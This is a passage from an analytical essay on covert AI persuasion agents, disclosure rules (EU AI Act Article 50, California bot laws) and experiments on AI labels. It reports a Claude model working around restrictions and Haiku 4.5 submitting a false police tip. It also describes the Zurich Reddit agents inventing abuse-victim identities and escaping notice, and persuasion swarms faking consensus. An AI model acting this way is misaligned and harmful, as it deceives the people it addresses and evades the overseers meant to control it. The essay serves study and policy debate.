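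Each of the agents' comments was also the best of 16 drafts, whereas most people post the first thing they write. The rates therefore measure the whole procedure, not the ability of any one model. This seriously weakens the claim that language models argue better than people, but it does little to weaken premise 4, because a campaign group could use the same procedure.

The experiment also cannot show how much the agents gained by concealing what they were, because no condition labelled the comments as machine-written. The gain from concealment is the difference between the agents' 17% delta rate and the rate labelled agents would have achieved. Premise 3 depends on that difference, which could be anything from zero to most of the 17%. A delta also records only what the poster thought at the time, and the researchers report no later check on whether the change lasted.

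Published accounts of the experiment disagree about its size. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which the researchers posted on Reddit, while the archive later made public holds 1,532 comments. The archive covers only 33 of the 34 accounts the researchers created, so some of the 251 missing comments probably belong to the other account. Others may have disappeared before anyone compiled the archive. The researchers' abstract gives a lower figure of 1,061 posts because they wrote it while the experiment was still running. Counting posts instead of comments makes little difference, as the archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads.

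The final totals give a rate of 7.7 deltas per 100 comments, much closer to the pessimistic 6.6% than to the average of 14.6%. This suggests that the posts the researchers discarded produced few deltas.

### Invented lives

In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) told members that the agents had claimed to be, among other things, a victim of rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another agent claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The Decoder reports that one claimed to be a former surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy. These claims are of the same kind as the false parent's story about a daughter walking across the ring road.

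In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) measured how common such claims were in the 1,532 archived comments. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the features of each comment.

| Feature of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with the poster or corrects a premise | 93.3% |
| Refers to outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
| Claims personal experience | 64.7% |
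| Refers to a social identity in addressing the poster | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Claims formal training or qualifications | 3.9% |

An agent has no job, nationality or medical history, so the agents invented the identities in that 42.9% of comments. Many were probably less dramatic than the moderators' examples. One agent, for instance, said it worked in tech and described construction workers it claimed to have met. The share of comments claiming personal experience can be higher because a writer may mention something they have seen without stating who they are.

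The figure for identities is the more reliable of the two. Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 50 comments that the model had labelled positive for identity and 50 labelled negative, and found no systematic errors. For claims of experience, they report no check of these comments and rely on an earlier validation of the same labelling scheme. One of their examples of claimed experience is a defence of school detention that contains nothing personal in the lines they print.

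The researchers also looked for cues that encourage errors of judgement. The model labelled 43.8% of comments as appealing to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. For example, a comment might tell a story about one shelter resident as if it showed how shelters generally work. Two people checked 400 of the labels for these kinds of cues and agreed with the model about 95% of the time, but the researchers had also used those 400 cases to improve the model's instructions. If manipulation includes exploiting weaknesses in judgement, this is some evidence that the agents manipulated people, although human writers also tell vivid stories.

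Jaidka and Ahmed compared the agents with people by drawing on earlier studies of the forum, which found that most human comments contained no claim to authority and that members who did make one usually appealed to their own experience. Nearly all the agents' comments claimed authority, most often by citing outside sources. However, the researchers did not compare the agents' comments with human replies in the same threads, which they name as a priority for future work. Length may explain part of the difference, because the agents' comments had a median of 226 words and a longer comment has more room for a statistic and an anecdote.

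Nobody knows whether the invented identities made the comments more persuasive. The Decoder suggests that they belonged to the personalised condition, but the archive doesn't record which condition or model each comment came from, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the wording of the comments without relating it to the deltas. Somebody could still match the archive to the deltas and compare comments that claimed an identity with those that didn't. The result would be hard to interpret, because an agent was more likely to invent a trauma in a thread about trauma, but it would be the closest yet to a test of premise 3 on a real forum.

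### The dispute over the experiment

In March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, the Zurich researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators told the members on 26 April. Ho (2025) reports that Reddit called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment".

In their message to the moderators, the researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI content and apologised. They argued that the question was important to society and that telling people about the agents would have made the study impossible. They added that members come to this forum to hear arguments against their own views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reproduces a discussion with members in which the researchers also argued that they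 had honoured the spirit of the rule, because a person reviewed and posted each comment.

The moderators objected that nobody had consented to the experiment or to having a model search their old posts for personal details. They also complained that the researchers had received approval for arguments based on people's values and then switched to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes from the instructions for profiling posters, which falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

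The claim that secrecy was necessary is only partly convincing. The researchers needed secrecy to find out how an undisclosed agent performs, but they did not need to invent rape survivors, and without a comparison condition in which agents were labelled, they could not measure how much difference secrecy made. The human review is no stronger a defence, because anyone who approved those comments was checking that they were not offensive or dangerous, and evidently not that they were true. Even that check seems to have failed at times. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, yet The Decoder describes an agent arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

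The moderators went too far in the other direction when they wrote that the research demonstrated "nothing new". They pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving anyone who had not consented. That is a far better way to treat people, and it is enough for many purposes. But it can't show how often real posters change their minds, because posters can't award deltas to new comments in a downloaded copy.

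The two sides also disagreed about what counts as harm. The university told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried more about the forum as a whole and asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. One reader commented under the article that they would stop being persuadable if such agents became common.

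That loss would fall on people who had nothing to do with the agents. A real survivor of abuse who posts on the forum now has to deal with readers who suspect that she is software. The university assessed the risk to individual posters and may have been right that this harm was small, but it left out the damage to a community whose members need to believe one another.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the study beforehand, in April 2024, as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review’* (2025) reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers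 did not follow it.

Afterwards, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such studies begin. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers apologised to the forum, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. As a result, the best field evidence on undisclosed agents is an eight-page summary that no journal has reviewed and other researchers cannot fully check.

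### Staying hidden and posting in volume

The experiment's evidence differs for the two parts of premise 4, covertness and scale. The agents did well on covertness. The researchers report that in four months nobody on the forum raised the concern that AI might have written the agents' comments. This agrees with the detection experiments described earlier, in which people often mistook agents with suitable personas for humans even when trying to spot agents.

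The agents were less successful at hiding from Reddit itself. Its spam filters shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users without notifying the account holder. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them. An operator using the same methods would lose about three in five accounts, though new ones are not hard to create.

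The experiment was also small, averaging about 15 comments a day across all the accounts, few enough for one person to review them all. That review was almost the only limit on the number. For each comment, software wrote 16 drafts, made 15 comparisons between them, did the screening and sometimes produced a profile. An operator who didn't care what the agents said could skip the review and comment on hundreds of threads a day, at least until the filters detected the activity.

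Operators have been running large networks of fake accounts with language models since at least 2023. That year, the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* summarised a case study by Yang and Menczer, who had found over a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen pictures, promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news sites, and replied to and shared one another's posts. Software designed to recognise machine-written text could not tell them from human accounts, but Yang and Menczer could identify them by the way they acted together, a method relevant to auditing. The case study showed that covert use at scale is possible, but the number of accounts does not measure how many people read or believed their posts.

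Flooding a consultation with submissions doesn't require a language model, as the net neutrality consultation showed. In October 2023, the British government asked the public about plans to restrict smoking and vaping, and received 118,756 responses. Its health department judged that bots had submitted 90,835 of them, or 76%, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all the bot submissions opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, four out of five supported restrictions. If all the valid respondents answered that question, counting every submission would have cut the apparent support from about 80% to about 19%.

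When Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published their study of the consultation in October 2026, press reports such as Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) attributed the flagged responses to AI. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) notes that these responses contained no free text, only multiple-choice answers, and that all but two of them answered just three questions. A simple script could submit such answers 90,000 times. There is no sign that whoever sent the responses used a language model, and Maani and Gilmore could not find out who sent them or check the department's classification themselves.

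The department excluded the fake responses from its analysis, and they failed to stop the ban on disposable vapes. They were easy to spot because they were so alike. An agent could have written 90,000 different letters, posing as worried shopkeepers and as former smokers who credit vapes with helping them quit, and officials would have had a much harder time deciding which to discard. The consultation is evidence that somebody wanted to fake public opinion on this scale, but not that agents have done so.

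AI companies' reports on the misuse of their own models describe more capable operations, though the measured effects are again small. Jaidka and Ahmed cite five campaigns that OpenAI stopped in 2024, and note that operators have used models to write comments and create fake personas in campaigns that never gained traction. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation more like the one in the school thread. Its operator used Claude to run more than 100 political personas and to choose when each would comment on, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral.

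In its February 2026 threat report, OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with status reports, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. A refusal by one company's model evidently doesn't prevent a campaign when the operator has other tools. The staff and account numbers indicate the size of the effort but don't measure how many people it persuaded.

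Company reports include only the campaigns that investigators caught, and campaigns that nobody notices may be more effective. But an unnoticed agent that persuades people looks the same from outside as one that persuades nobody, so the absence of evidence can't be counted as success. The r/ChangeMyView experiment is valuable, despite its faults, because it is one of the few cases in which anybody recorded how readers responded. Its 137 deltas are evidence that readers reconsidered their opinions, while the far more numerous 90,835 fake responses did not change the government's decision.

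### Coordinated agents and false consensus

The ten "parents" in the school thread could make an opinion look widely shared, which a single one could not. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, Schroeder and colleagues argue that groups of cooperating agents could fake this kind of consensus. Accounts in older botnets tend to repeat the same message. In a swarm, as the researchers define it, each agent keeps its own identity and memory, and the agents pursue a common goal while varying what they write. They also adapt to responses and need little human supervision.

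A false consensus is persuasive because people treat separate witnesses as separate evidence, which is usually sensible. Suppose a resident thinks that there is a 20% chance that the walk to the new school is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. She reads a parent's account of a near miss and judges that she would be twice as likely to see such a post if the walk were dangerous. This doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If ten parents independently report near misses, she doubles the odds ten times:

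1/4 × 2¹⁰ = 256

Odds of 256 to 1 are a probability of over 99%. But if a campaign group wrote all ten posts, it would have written them whether or not the walk was dangerous, so they are no evidence and her estimate should still be 20%. Few residents do sums like this, and most would discount ten similar stories to some extent. But the example shows that ten posts, each of them dull, can add up to a large mistake even for someone who reasons well, if she doesn't know that they have a common source.

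Schroeder and colleagues predict a danger that nobody has yet measured. Its components exist. Commercial operators have run many personas with one model, members of one forum failed to notice agents for months, and the accounts in Yang and Menczer's botnet replied to one another. But the r/ChangeMyView accounts rarely appeared in the same thread (the archive has only 17 more comments than threads), so that experiment did not test whether agents that support each other are more persuasive than agents working alone. Nobody appears to have shown that a swarm has changed opinion in a real community.

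Fake accounts probably have much more influence in small communities. Ten would be lost among the millions of real people and the other campaigns in a national argument about immigration. On a town forum where 30 people are discussing a school, ten agents posing as parents would make up a quarter of the participants. Local discussions have received less attention than elections, perhaps because the stakes are lower, but influencing them would take far fewer agents, and a councillor might well read every post.

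### Harm that no operator intended

The Zurich researchers wanted to warn the public about manipulation, and their abstract ends by urging platforms to build better defences. Their agents still told invented stories of abuse to survivors of abuse. This can happen even when an operator means well, because an instruction to be persuasive leaves the choice of methods to the model, and claiming personal experience is an obvious method.

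An agent can also post something false when its operator isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and in the company's own work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

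In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The agent was not maintaining a persona or promoting an opinion. It simply had access to the form, and a tip from a machine looks much like one from a witness.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal, though it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But a false tip about a murder could lead detectives to the wrong person, and nobody at Anthropic had been watching closely enough to stop this one. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

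## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Telling people that they are talking to a machine is the simplest of the three proposed safeguards, and the European Union and several US states now require it in some form. If the false tip to the Philadelphia police had carried a notice that a machine sent it, the recipients would have known how to treat it without a spam filter. How well a notice works depends on what information it contains and what it is meant to change.

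### Three kinds of notice

Identity disclosure means telling people that they are talking to a machine. A content label marks a particular text, picture or recording as machine-made, whoever published it. Intent disclosure means telling people what an agent is trying to achieve and how its operator has instructed it.

| Notice | What it might say in the school thread | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
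| Identity disclosure | "This account is an AI" | Who runs the account, and why |
| Content label | "AI-generated text" | Whether a person stands behind the text |
| Intent disclosure | "This AI works for a campaign against the closure, and its instructions are to change your mind" | Whether its arguments are any good |

A content label would be accurate on the post by the resident who had a model polish her three objections, though some readers might wrongly conclude that no resident holds those views. An identity notice would be false, because anyone who replies is talking to her.

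Notices also have different aims. One is to let people make an informed choice about whether to reply, how much to confide and how far to trust the answers. A notice achieves this if people see and understand it, even if they then carry on as before. A second aim is to reduce anthropomorphism, and a third is to reduce persuasion, which a notice achieves only if people's opinions move less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) mainly stress informed decisions and well-judged trust, though they also mention manipulation at scale. A notice that doesn't reduce persuasion in an experiment may therefore still help people make informed choices.

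### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides its duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. The campaign group in the school thread would be a deployer and might also be a provider.

| Duty | Who has it | Main exceptions |
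|---|---|---|
| Design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Provider | The AI nature is obvious; the law authorises the system for fighting crime |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Help with standard editing; authorised crime-fighting |
| Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, human review combined with editorial responsibility; authorised crime-fighting |

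The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI was not delayed. The only delayed part is the duty to mark content for detection by software. An amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 27 July 2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply.

The notice must appear no later than the first interaction. According to the European Commission, a line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant" or a mark that only software can read. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, AI companions and conversations with children. A system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused. The second condition is useful because most participants in RealityTest, the UK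 study described earlier, didn't ask directly.

The exception for obvious cases applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the other party is an AI. It covers a coding assistant sold only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot open to the public. A bank customer using such a chatbot is therefore entitled to a notice even if they expect a machine.

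The guidelines cover bots on social networks. They also add a requirement missing from the summary of the duty, that an agent dealing with people should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. For the school thread, this would mean naming the campaign group, which comes close to intent disclosure. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

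It is less clear who would have to add the notice. Article 50 covers AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a company that only rents out a model need not make other people's agents disclose themselves, although the Commission encourages it to help. The campaign group may count as a provider if it builds its own posting software around the model, because the guidelines include organisations that develop a system in-house for their own use. But the definition requires putting a system into service under one's own name or trademark, and the group uses the false parent to hide its name. A sensible court would probably not exempt the group for this reason, but the wording is open to argument.

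The labelling duty fits the group better. A town's plan to close a school is a matter of public interest, since the guidelines include local politics and public services. An open forum probably has enough readers for a post to count as published, though a small private chat group of parents would not. The group could avoid the label if someone reviewed the posts and took editorial responsibility for them, but the review has to include fact-checking by a person with relevant knowledge, and the responsible person or body should be publicly identifiable. The campaign worker's approval of 200 posts a day without reading them would not qualify as review. The false parent's posts would not pass a proper review either, because a fact-checker would have to ask about the daughter.

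Two exclusions leave gaps. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to label the results, and the Commission gives the example of someone spreading deepfakes on social media. A resident who ran ten "parents" by herself, unpaid, would probably not have this duty either. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt, and the guidelines give the example of a study testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. A European repeat of the r/ChangeMyView experiment might therefore be lawful under Article 50 even if users were not told they were talking to an AI, and preventing it would depend on research ethics and the platform's rules.

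### American and Chinese rules

California's 2018 bot law covers much less. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California only if the bot's user intends to mislead the person about its artificial identity, does so to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication, and is trying to bring about a sale or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

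If the school were in California, even the ten "parents" would probably be legal under this law, since a council's decision to close a school is neither a sale nor an election. The false parent with true figures might be legal even before a referendum, if her story about the ring road did not count as deceiving anyone about the content. An operator could also argue that a worker who presses "approve" takes the account outside the law, because the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated account on which "all or substantially all" of the activity is not the result of a person.

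A 2025 bill would have closed most of these gaps. As introduced, it required every bot, whatever its purpose, to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and not try to mislead anyone about its identity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of the bill, proposed placing these duties on the person using the bot and adding a way to enforce them. The bill passed the Assembly but was held in a Senate committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *AB 410* (2025).

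State legislators have since concentrated on companion chatbots, programs that people return to for friendship or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted 12 states with such laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that nearly all the new state chatbot laws require a clear statement that the user is not talking to a human.

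The strictest rules protect children. The California Legislature's *SB243* requires a Californian operator that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the companion is AI. By default, the operator must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is not human and that they should take a break. An operator could avoid these duties by not finding out how old its users are. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, a second law, signed in September 2026, addresses this by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. New York has gone beyond notices and, from 1 January 2027, will bar developers from designing chatbots that pretend to children that they are human, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

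Companion laws do little for the residents of the town forum. Washington's law, for example, covers chatbots that sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It exempts certain business bots and general virtual assistants, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). An agent that argues with strangers about bus routes fits the law's definition poorly, and the clinic's booking assistant may fall under the business exemption.

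China's internet regulator took a similar approach to companions in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft required providers to make clear that users were dealing with AI and not a person, and to repeat the reminder when users first opened the service, logged in again or showed signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break. Unlike California's three-hour rule, which depends only on time, the draft tied some reminders to the user's behaviour.

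### What companies and platforms require

Platforms can act faster than legislators and can punish an account without knowing who owns it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook tightened its rules on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio in December 2026. Facebook already required creators to label such material. Now, if its software detects an unlabelled post, Facebook stops recommending it and tells the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Creators who repeatedly leave out labels face restrictions on their whole profile or Page. Facebook also limits the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person unless they carry an "AI-generated Page" tag. Instagram is introducing similar rules.

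This rule requires a content label and enforces it by limiting reach, a penalty that matters to people who want an audience. It matters less to the false parent, who needs only the 30 people already in the thread. The rule covers only realistic visuals and audio, so her text posts could not break it, although her profile picture might.

Most large social media companies also have policies on bots, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research in which bots built on models such as ChatGPT easily set up accounts that the platforms neither detected nor removed. The committee's analysis also describes Liv, a chatbot that Meta itself released on Facebook, which presented itself as a Black queer mother of two. Meta has announced a tool that lets influencers create AI versions of themselves to talk to followers, and said that these versions would carry clear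 and persistent disclosures.

### Labels and intent notices in experiments

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message has little effect on how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone who read about a given policy saw the same text, but some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author.

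Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The AI label and no label differed by only 0.1 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

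Labels had a good chance of affecting persuasion in this study, because the researchers chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. But calling the model an "expert" may have added to its authority, so a plain label might reduce persuasion slightly more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that an identity notice had no effect in conversation, but disclosing the chatbot's intent had a large effect. All 1,500 British participants talked with the same chatbot, which tried to win their support for a policy. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. For the third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion, and an order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

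| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Identity | 13.1 |
| Identity, intent and instructions | 6.3 |

After statistical adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the identity notice, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so its failure can't be explained by people missing it. Adding the intent notice cut persuasion by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3. It also led people to argue back more in their heads, rate the conversation as more manipulative and favour heavier penalties for the campaign, but it didn't make them noticeably angrier.

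An honest campaign would probably lose less than this. All three groups had been told that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so they already had some idea of its purpose. The third card added detail, including proof that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal. Those orders may account for much of the drop, and an honest campaign would have none to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the package as a whole and can't say which part caused the drop. Showing a fourth group the stance and method without the order to conceal would help settle this.

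A smaller shift in opinion isn't always an improvement, either. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, but not whether they moved in the right direction. A resident who reads an intent notice may discount correct bus times along with a false class size. Informed choice is a stronger argument for disclosing intent. On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, influence wrongs people when it has a purpose they can't take into account, and this notice states the purpose.

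### What unmasking an agent would do

The conversation experiment reveals little about what would happen if forum members learned that the false parent was a machine, because 98 to 99% of participants in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

The message experiment comes closer to testing the effect of unmasking an AI. With no label, only 31% of readers thought that an AI had written the text, while 39% thought a person had and the rest were unsure. Most readers therefore learned something new from the AI label, but it made no difference to their opinions. Comparing the AI label with the human label comes closer still, because one group believed the message came from a human expert and the other knew it came from a machine.

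Gallegos and colleagues repeated that comparison using only participants who had believed their label. Persuasion was 1.8 points lower with the AI label, just under a fifth of the average shift, with an interval from 3.7 points lower to 0.1 higher. This may be a real effect that the study was too small to establish. It could also come from the exclusions, which removed 74 people who doubted the human label but only 29 who doubted the AI label, so the remaining groups were not quite comparable. Among older participants, the gap was about three points and was statistically significant. In the conspiracy-theory study by Boissin and colleagues, people's belief about their partner made little difference, which is consistent with the main result.

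All of this concerns arguments that readers can weigh for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately used messages based on evidence and expert opinion, and they expect readers to penalize AI authorship more when the writing is more personal and human-sounding. That is plausible, because AI authorship doesn't make correct class sizes wrong, but it does undermine the story about the ring road, which is evidence only if the daughter exists.

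When people find out probably matters too. People who see a label at the top of a conversation can discount what follows, but a resident who learns the truth after six weeks has already formed an opinion and may have forgotten which post led to it. She might drop the opinion, keep it for other reasons or turn against the campaign's cause. The moderators' announcement on r/ChangeMyView was in effect a late disclosure of this kind. Researchers could have measured its effect by asking the people who had awarded deltas to the agents whether they still held their new opinions.

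### Anthropomorphism and reminders

Identity disclosure corrects the resident's mistake but helps the clinic's patient much less, since the patient already knows that the booking assistant is software. In the experiments by Kadambi, Schimmelpfennig and their colleagues, people who knew that they were talking to a chatbot still found it human-like. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that the identity notice had practically no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. The intent notice lowered their warmth by five points out of 100, which suggests that an agent's purpose affects people's warmth towards it more than the fact that it is a machine.

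Legislators hope that repeated reminders will work where a single notice does not. They are meant to help because people's awareness that they are talking to a machine can fade over weeks of intimate conversation. A reminder may also help by interrupting the conversation. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for three hours might go to bed when a message appears, regardless of its content.

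The experiments on notices showed people one notice in one short session, so they provide little evidence for either effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even the intent notice may become less effective as people get used to it, and the European Commission worries about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a message that is always there. California's rule combines a reminder that the companion isn't human with advice to take a break, so if children used companions less after the law took effect, even good data wouldn't show which of the two had helped.

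Reminders could also do harm. Suppose a lonely user tells a companion about a death in the family, and the reply opens with a statement that nobody is there. The user already knew this, and hearing it then may feel like a rejection. The European guidelines call for reminders in settings where users may express distress, which is also where a badly timed one could hurt most. A trial could test for this harm by randomly giving companion users identity reminders, prompts to take a break, both or neither, and following their attachment, loneliness and distress for several weeks. Until someone runs such a trial, the three-hour interval is better understood as a precaution than as an intervention known to work. A reminder at the start of a session, or when the user seems confused, carries less risk.

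### Names, faces and lasting identities

Developers can instead remove the cues that make a notice necessary. Proposals of this kind advise against giving social agents human names, avatars or one stable human identity. SOTOPIA makes a similar point about identity, arguing that an agent that plays many characters is less likely to seem like a single person.

Leaving out a human name is easy and probably helps a little. In the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a human name combined with emoji and other changes to presentation had only a small effect, so removing the name alone would presumably have an even smaller one. Warmth and close attention to the user make an assistant seem more human even without a name. They are the larger part of the problem, and they would remain if a developer called the clinic's assistant "Booking Service" but trained it to sound as though it cares.

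The advice is much more useful against agents that pose as humans. The name "Karen, Mill Lane" beside a picture of a woman implies that she is the one writing, and a notice elsewhere on the page would have to counter that impression. The European guidelines treat a human profile picture as a reason to think that a chatbot's AI nature is not obvious, and they do not count human-like representations that may mislead users as disclosure. An agent shown with a human face should therefore have its AI label beside that face.

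The advice against a stable identity should distinguish stable human identities, which mislead people, from stable machine ones. An agent that changed its name every week would be harder to mistake for one person, but it would also be harder to hold to account, and on a forum it would start to resemble the ten "parents". If the agent instead kept a single account called, for example, "Campaign Bot, Keep Our School Open", neighbours could look up what it said last month and moderators would know whom to contact. The agent could also remember earlier conversations without inventing a human life story.

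### Whether deceivers would comply

The obvious objection to all these rules is that people who mean to deceive, such as romance scammers, won't follow them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that bad actors probably would not disclose, but replied that notices from everyone else would teach people how common bots are and make them more alert. That might happen, but people might also come to expect a label on every machine and take an unlabelled account for a human, which would help deceivers. The laboratory results can't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on what people see every day.

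A duty to disclose makes concealment itself punishable. Under California's present law, a prosecutor has to prove an intention to mislead, a deception about content and a connection to a sale or an election. Under a plain duty like the one in the failed bill, the prosecutor would only have to prove that the account was a bot and that its operator had not said so. The operator of a bot posing as a parent could not then defend the posts by showing that the class sizes in them were true. Some of the new state laws also let individuals sue without waiting for the state to act. Orrick names those in Oregon and Washington, which allow claims for statutory damages.

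Punishment deters only if it is likely enough. An operator who cares about nothing except results will conceal an agent when

B > p × F

where B is the benefit of concealment, p the chance that an authority catches and fines the operator, and F the fine. If concealment is worth €10,000 to a campaign and the chance of a fine is 1%, the fine would have to be over €1 million to remove the incentive.

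The AI Act's maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. If the school campaign counted as a small enterprise with a turnover of €200,000, it could be fined at most €6,000, which is less than a benefit of €10,000 even if it were certain to be caught. If it didn't count as an enterprise, the limit would be €15 million, but the Act also requires fines to be proportionate.

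Anonymous operators are unlikely to be detected. Nobody has identified whoever flooded the British vaping consultation, and authorities cannot fine an operator they haven't identified. National authorities do most of the enforcing under Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and a platform that merely carries an agent's posts isn't responsible for labelling them. A rule would have much more force against operators that have a public name and lawyers who read the guidelines, such as companies, universities, registered campaigns and the firms that sell agent software.

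The size of B depends on what the agent says. If a campaign's arguments don't rely on who is making them, the experiments suggest that an identity notice barely reduces its influence, so it has little reason to break the law. An agent that relies on an invented life loses the most, because the notice reveals that its evidence is made up. The agents that mislead people least will therefore tend to comply most willingly with an identity rule. Getting even honest campaigns to disclose their intent is harder, since disclosure may halve their influence and damage their reputation, while a competitor that stays hidden loses nothing. An operator can also misdescribe its own instructions, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and verifiable.

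## Rewarding task success instead of influence

Unlike a disclosure rule, which applies once an agent is talking to people, the second safeguard applies during training, to the agent's reward. Wang and colleagues say they rewarded their negotiating agent for task outcomes, not influence, and avoided optimising it for emotional persuasion. They do not define either commitment, and for some tasks, rewarding outcomes instead of influence makes no difference.

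### Where the two rewards differ

Let y be a result that a developer can state in advance and check afterwards, such as an entry in a restaurant's reservation book. A task-based reward depends only on that result:

R = f(y)

An influence-based reward depends on a change in the other party. If x₀ measures a belief, a feeling or a way of behaving before the conversation and x₁ measures it afterwards, the reward rises with the difference:

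R = x₁ − x₀

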